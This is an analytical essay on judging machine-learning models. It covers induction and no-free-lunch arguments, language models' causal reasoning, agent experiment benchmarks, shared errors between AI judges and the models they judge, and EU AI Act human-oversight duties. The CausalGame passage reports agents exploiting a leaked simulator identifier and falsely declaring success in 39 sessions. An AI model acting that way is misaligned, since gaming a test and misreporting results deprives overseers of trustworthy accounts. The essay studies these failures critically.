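A local track record, which gives the model's accuracy on similar cases, has moderate support from Behzad and colleagues and from the three experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In those experiments, it helped only if people would otherwise have missed the model's failures and could correct them once warned. People also relied more on the AI when they saw no warning. Gurney and colleagues recommend such records for clinical software, but the 272 participants were members of the public guessing incomes. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar, which is the reference-class problem again.

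Asking people to decide before they see a model's advice keeps their opinion independent. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those. If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, decides the cases where they disagree, overall accuracy rises to about 90%. Real errors overlap, so the gain will usually be smaller. If the first doctor sees the advice before answering, her agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

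*Beyond AI advice* favours combining independent judgements in this way over giving people advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that interfaces which made people think before seeing or accepting advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked these interfaces less. People who answer first may also cling to their answer, as most did in the age experiment. A fixed rule for combining the person's answer with the machine's avoids this, provided somebody has tested it on past cases.

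Abstention means that the system gives no advice when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had counted only when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and the participant's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants and 60% for the AI. The result is promising, but it does not test abstention directly, because nobody worked under this rule and the participants had already seen the advice when they answered. The rule also would not prevent errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

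Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of their experiments tried this, and the average gain was not statistically significant. A Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, offers better evidence. A program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each image, and the radiologists could see the score. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. This supports the arrangement as a whole but doesn't show how well the radiologists judged individual scores.

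Training with feedback is the hardest aid to assess. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn from exposure, rather than explanation, when to trust a system. But in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, every group had ten practice cases and learned the right answer after each decision, so there was no comparison group without feedback. Feedback at work is also slower and less complete than in the experiment. A doctor who overrides the model and admits a patient will usually never learn whether the patient would have been safe at home.

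## Whether the judge has to be a person

The claim that the judge must be a person can mean that no machine could do the judging, that people do it better than machines, or that a person has to answer for the result. Only an argument could establish that no machine could ever do it. Experiments can compare people with machines, though the results may change with each generation of models. People often misjudge a model's predictions, but that doesn't show that a machine would judge them better. Who has to answer for a decision is a question of law and ethics, and it would stay open even if machines judged better than people.

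The argument that no machine could do it has four premises:

1. Every learner generalises by assumptions that its data do not supply.
2. A model's data often cannot test its assumptions about sampling and causes.
3. Something outside the model must therefore judge those assumptions.
4. That something is a person.

### Why learning needs assumptions

The first premise goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't justify it, because a future unlike the past involves no contradiction. The past success of such expectations doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

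In the 1990s, David Wolpert stated the problem mathematically in the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose three yes-or-no findings completely determine whether a patient survives, and a hospital has seen six of the eight possible kinds of patient. The table shows how many mistakes two models would make on the other two kinds.

| What happens to the unseen kinds | Model that predicts survival for both | Model that predicts death for both |
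|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first survives | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second survives | 1 | 1 |
| Both die | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Every other model also averages one mistake in two. If the four possibilities are equally likely, choosing the model with the best held-out score is no better for the hospital than choosing the one with the worst. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

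Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject that conclusion. Anyone who treats the four possibilities as equally likely has already assumed that the six known kinds of patient reveal nothing about the other two, and therefore that learning is impossible. Wolpert held that people who prefer one algorithm must justify weighting the possibilities differently. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his equal weighting and has not done so.

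They do accept the weaker result that any algorithm that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the example, if the truth is the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts for the two unseen kinds, an algorithm that always makes those opposite predictions will get both right. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) similarly concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude some conceivable worlds.

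Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard algorithms take a second input besides data, a set of candidate rules that the developer supplies. In logistic regression, for example, the developer assumes that findings add up in the log odds. Given the set, theory can show that choosing the rule with the lowest training error yields one that performs nearly as well as the best rule in the set as examples accumulate, and that choosing the rule with the highest error doesn't. This justifies the method relative to the developer's assumption, which is at least explicit.

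The assumption itself still needs support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who hold that each inference rests on its own local assumption rather than on a general principle that nature is uniform. A hospital, for example, only has to defend something like "we will admit patients next year by the same rules as this year", which somebody can investigate. The investigation will rely on further assumptions, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter.

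The first premise therefore holds, but it holds for people too. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines two scientists who each choose among their favourite algorithms. Each scientist then amounts to a learning algorithm, and the theorem gives no assumption-free reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. The theorem may not apply to human judges, because it covers only fixed rules for drawing conclusions from data, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that everyday reasoning may not follow such rules. But a doctor does better than the pneumonia network mainly because she knows things that aren't in its data, and a program can use outside knowledge too.

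### What the data can refute

The second premise says "often" because data can refute many of these assumptions in part, even when they can't confirm them.

| Assumption | Evidence that would count against it | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future cases are exchangeable | The model's errors grow over time | A change of policy next month |
| The sample represents the target population | Its mix of ages differs from the census | Traits that no census records |
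| There is no hidden confounder | The treatment seems to work before it could have | A confounder that this comparison misses |
| The causal graph is right | Two quantities are related when the graph implies they aren't | Other graphs that imply the same independences |

A program can run all these checks. Suppose a hospital lists 200 patients in order of admission, and the model's ten largest errors all fall among the last 100. If the patients were exchangeable, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand, so something has probably changed. But if the errors are evenly spread, the hospital has learned only that nothing obvious changed during those 200 admissions.

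The premise also covers only the model's own data. Other data can often answer questions that the model's data cannot, as the official count of vaccine doses did for the surveys and a randomised trial did for hormone therapy. The theorems on causation and selection allow for such sources and apply to both people and programs.

### What has to be outside the model

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe the use of a learned model as two inferences. The model infers from its training cases to new ones, and its users infer that the setting where they will use it is similar enough to the one where they tested it. The model's inference is only as good as theirs, so Spelda and Stritecky want researchers to study these human assumptions as carefully as they study algorithms.

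That supports the third premise. But Spelda and Stritecky add that the distinction between human and machine inference "ceases to play any role" in justification, because both go from observed cases to unobserved ones and neither can be shown to be reliable without circular reasoning. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they conclude that we should give up on proving reliability and settle for optimality.

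Schurz's method is itself an algorithm. It keeps score of several forecasting methods and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. If success in each round lies between 0 and 1, then with m methods and n rounds

$$\text{best method's average success} - \text{its own average success} \le 1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, so a program can decide which of several rival assumptions to rely on without assuming that any of them is true. However, the program is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best method on the list. If all ten fail to predict the danger to asthma patients, their average will too. The program also needs to know the outcomes, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused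 would have repaid.

Most serious uses therefore require something other than the model and its records. Under the first three premises, this could be a person, another machine trained on a great deal of text about the subject, or a machine that can run experiments. The fourth premise has to rule out both kinds of machine, and the evidence on both has grown quickly since 2023.

### Machines that have read about causes

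In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked language models questions such as which of two named quantities causes the other. The models did better than algorithms that analyse data. A later version of the 2022 survey *Deep Causal Learning* reports that they also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly, 20 percentage points more than earlier methods. The models had no measurements to analyse, but they can use the names of the variables and a description of the problem, as *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) explains. For example, a model trained on text about mountains can identify that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

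Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, objected that this isn't causal reasoning. The training text states many causal facts, so a system that learns only which sentences go together can repeat those facts, as a parrot would. They offered this as a conjecture, with some supporting experiments.

The objection about recitation matters less than it may seem when deciding who can judge a model. Most doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous because they were taught it or read it, not because they ran their own experiments. A judge who recited that fact at the right moment would have caught the error in the pneumonia model. Recitation fails when nobody has written the relevant fact down, which is common with the routines of a particular hospital.

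Later work has tried to measure how much of this is recitation. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). One of them, Amit Sharma, also worked on the optimistic 2023 paper. They gave GPT-4 the name of a well-known causal graph and the list of its quantities, and asked for the arrows. It reproduced three small textbook graphs perfectly, but none of the arrows in four graphs that experts had published more recently.

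They then had a language model build graphs by asking about one quantity at a time, and scored the results by F1. This score combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method finds. It was 0.93 on Asia, a famous graph about lung disease. The table gives results for the newer graphs. PC is a standard causal discovery algorithm, and the combined method makes PC keep the arrows that the language model proposed.

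| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid in the lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid complications (63 quantities) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The language model clearly added information that the data didn't contain, even on graphs it had probably never seen. But it was far from reliable, and every method failed on the largest graph. The combined scores may overstate how well the method works, because when no real data were available, the researchers generated artificial data from the experts' own graph. The experts are also an uncertain standard, since the five who drew the Alzheimer's graph disagreed widely and kept the arrows that at least two of them agreed on.

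Newer tests suggest that memory explains success on some graphs but not others. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano could write out the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no recall of the others. *DMCD* (2026) combines a language model with statistical tests, and its probes found no sign that memorised graphs explained its results, though it acknowledges that variable names can give away much of the answer. A developer who wants a language model to review a hospital's dataset should describe how the hospital admits and treats patients, because with column names alone the model would rely on textbook knowledge.

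### Machines that run experiments

Experiments can reveal a cause that nobody has discovered, which reading can't do. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language-model agents design drones. Each agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it had to submit a final design. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals a drone to the enemy, and the agent sees the damage only on drones that return. Suppose 40 of 100 drones with working antennas return, and 80 of 100 with broken antennas. Two thirds of the returning drones then have broken antennas, and an agent that ignores the missing drones will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones.

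The best agent's drones survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written report, so most successful designs came from trial and error. Agents also did two things that would be serious faults in a judge. Some found the hidden scenario through an identifier that the simulator leaked, and in 39 sessions agents declared success for designs that had fallen well short.

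*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Each agent had to repair an artificial production system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose results had dropped. It had about 25 controls to try and could choose 15 experiments, each on 400 units. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so background reading was a poor guide. A repair passed if it recovered at least 90% of the improvement that the best repair would bring. For example, if the best repair would raise output from 60 to 80, the agent had to reach at least 78.

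The table shows how often three leading models found a passing repair for some of the hidden problems.

| Hidden problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding makes a harmless quantity look causal | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection has filtered the records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| One control changes only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
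| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 43% of all problems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%, counting only cases in which the agent also explained the causes well enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. These rates are too low to rely on, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that no machine could do the job. In about half of the cases, a machine dealt with selection or confounding that would have misled anyone who used only the records.

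The agents failed mostly in their choice of experiments. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination, and those that did try a working repair almost always recommended it. When they were given the causal question, several models were right at least 96% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, yet it almost never repaired a system, so answering a causal question evidently takes a different ability from working out which question to ask.

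Chen and colleagues compare the agents with scripted procedures rather than with human scientists, so the results don't show that people would do better. A simulated ward is also much more convenient than a real one, because it lists every control and lets the agent give 400 patients any treatment. In a hospital, somebody has to approve each experiment, and most of these 15 would never get approval.

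### Research that its authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the whole task, from choosing data to drawing conclusions. They gave the central questions of two unpublished research papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for the model's own computation. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets cases unlike those it learned from, which a judge of learned models also needs to detect.

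The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they chose their evidence badly, testing their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropping them when those tests failed. The agent working on detection then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

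The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later named. But the reviews listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewing program never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues note that this doesn't prove it can recognise good research, since both papers were bad.

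The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. In a repeat of the detection task, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, though it did find real data with a natural shift. Stronger models have since appeared. For now, the study is decent evidence that people who have spent months on a question judge data for it better than the agents did, but it is weak evidence about people with less time or expertise.

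People don't have an impressive record either. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare errors in machine learning with those behind the replication crisis in psychology, where many published findings did not hold up when others repeated the experiments. Psychologists drew general conclusions about human behaviour from samples of Western university students, and decided which outliers to remove after seeing how the choice affected the result. They made these mistakes even though they ran experiments, had training in statistics and could use all their background knowledge. Machine-learning researchers have made much the same mistakes with benchmark data. So only some people are better judges, and only on some tasks. A fair test would give experts and machines the same dataset with planted faults and the same time to find them.

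### Shared mistakes and who checks the checker

A second judge is worth less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a checker on its own misses one error in five. If the checker's blind spots have nothing to do with the model's, 10% × 20% = 2% of cases end in an undetected error. If the checker shares the assumption behind half of the model's errors and misses all of those, the figure is

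$$10\%\times(0.5\times100\%+0.5\times20\%)=6\%$$

A machine judge may share the mistakes of the model it judges, since developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

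People can also share a model's mistakes. A model learns from records that doctors wrote, and a doctor who trained in the same hospital may find its errors natural. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were useful because they knew about the treatment, which the model's data omitted. A program with access to the treatment records might have found the same explanation. The check needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the model's data, and people have often been the easiest source to find.

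The remaining defence of the fourth premise is a regress argument, but human judgement doesn't logically end the regress any more than a program does. The argument is that if a program checks the model, something must check the program, and the chain has to end somewhere, so it had better end with a person. But a person's judgement rests on assumptions too. For example, a doctor believes that asthma patients need intensive care because of what she learned from earlier cases, and someone could ask whether those cases were representative.

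In practice, people stop checking when they have evidence that the original error could not easily have affected, such as an official count, a randomised trial or later outcomes. They also stop when someone with the authority to decide says that the evidence is enough. Someone has to be responsible for that decision, which is a good reason to have a person make it, but this doesn't show that a machine would be unable to weigh the evidence. The four premises therefore establish that a model needs an outside judge, but they don't rule out a machine as that judge.

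### Trust in a model nobody can inspect

A person who has to answer for a model's use often cannot follow how it works. Philosophers have asked when trust in such a model is still warranted.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and others have since applied it to machine learning. On this view, a user may believe a result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody has followed every step. Users can find evidence of reliability in tests of whether the program does what its designers intended and matches the world, checks that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of similar methods, and the knowledge of the experts who built and used it.

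Trusting a model for its track record, as people already trust thermometers, seems reasonable up to a point, but how often the model is right depends on the cases and the purpose. The pneumonia network's record covered deaths under existing care, but no asthma patients treated at home. A user who relies on that record has to specify which cases and outcomes it covers, and still has to ask whether new cases resemble the old ones.

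In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the usual obstacle to understanding something through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting the patterns in the model with the thing being studied. Opacity, she argues, is seldom the obstacle. Her favourable example is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors have long known that the look of a lesion is related to cancer, so the network's success fits into existing knowledge. Her unfavourable example is a network that was said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. We can't tell from its accuracy whether it responded to anything about the faces themselves, as opposed to grooming or the way people take pictures for dating sites.

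By Sullivan's standard, a hospital that knew how treatment affected the records could have had good grounds to use an opaque network for pneumonia. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a particular network uses the accepted link. A network that classifies skin lesions may still rely on the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious ones, so someone also has to test for shortcuts. Both accounts expect the person who trusts the model to know what evidence there is, but neither requires her to have gathered it herself or rules out evidence that came from a machine.

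### The legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this by law for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. This makes developers legally responsible for the assumptions in the second premise.

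Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

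These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't remove it, and the experiments on reliance give little reason to think that a person who sees one prediction at a time will catch the wrong ones. Overriding the model can also do harm. If a model is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions and its overseer corrects half of its errors, she improves on it only if she wrongly reverses less than about 2.6% of its right answers, and few people in those experiments were that selective.

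In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator with little control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who has thirty seconds to approve each prediction would be in that position.

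A duty to oversee a model does little good if it consists of a person approving outputs she can't judge. It can be much more useful when it covers the whole system. The pneumonia team of the 1990s couldn't say which of the network's predictions were wrong, but they knew enough about one bad rule to keep the network away from patients. They had the authority to do so and would have had to explain themselves if they hadn't. Because a court can fine a company but not a model, legal responsibility can also push a company to pay for outside data or a trial that it would otherwise skip.

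Green proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, but an organisation could do so fairly cheaply. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could likewise mix past cases with known wrong predictions into a training session, then record how many of those errors the staff catch and how many correct predictions they reverse. This would test only for errors that are already known. In the 1990s, a hospital could easily have planted an asthma case, but nobody would have thought to plant one for chest pain.
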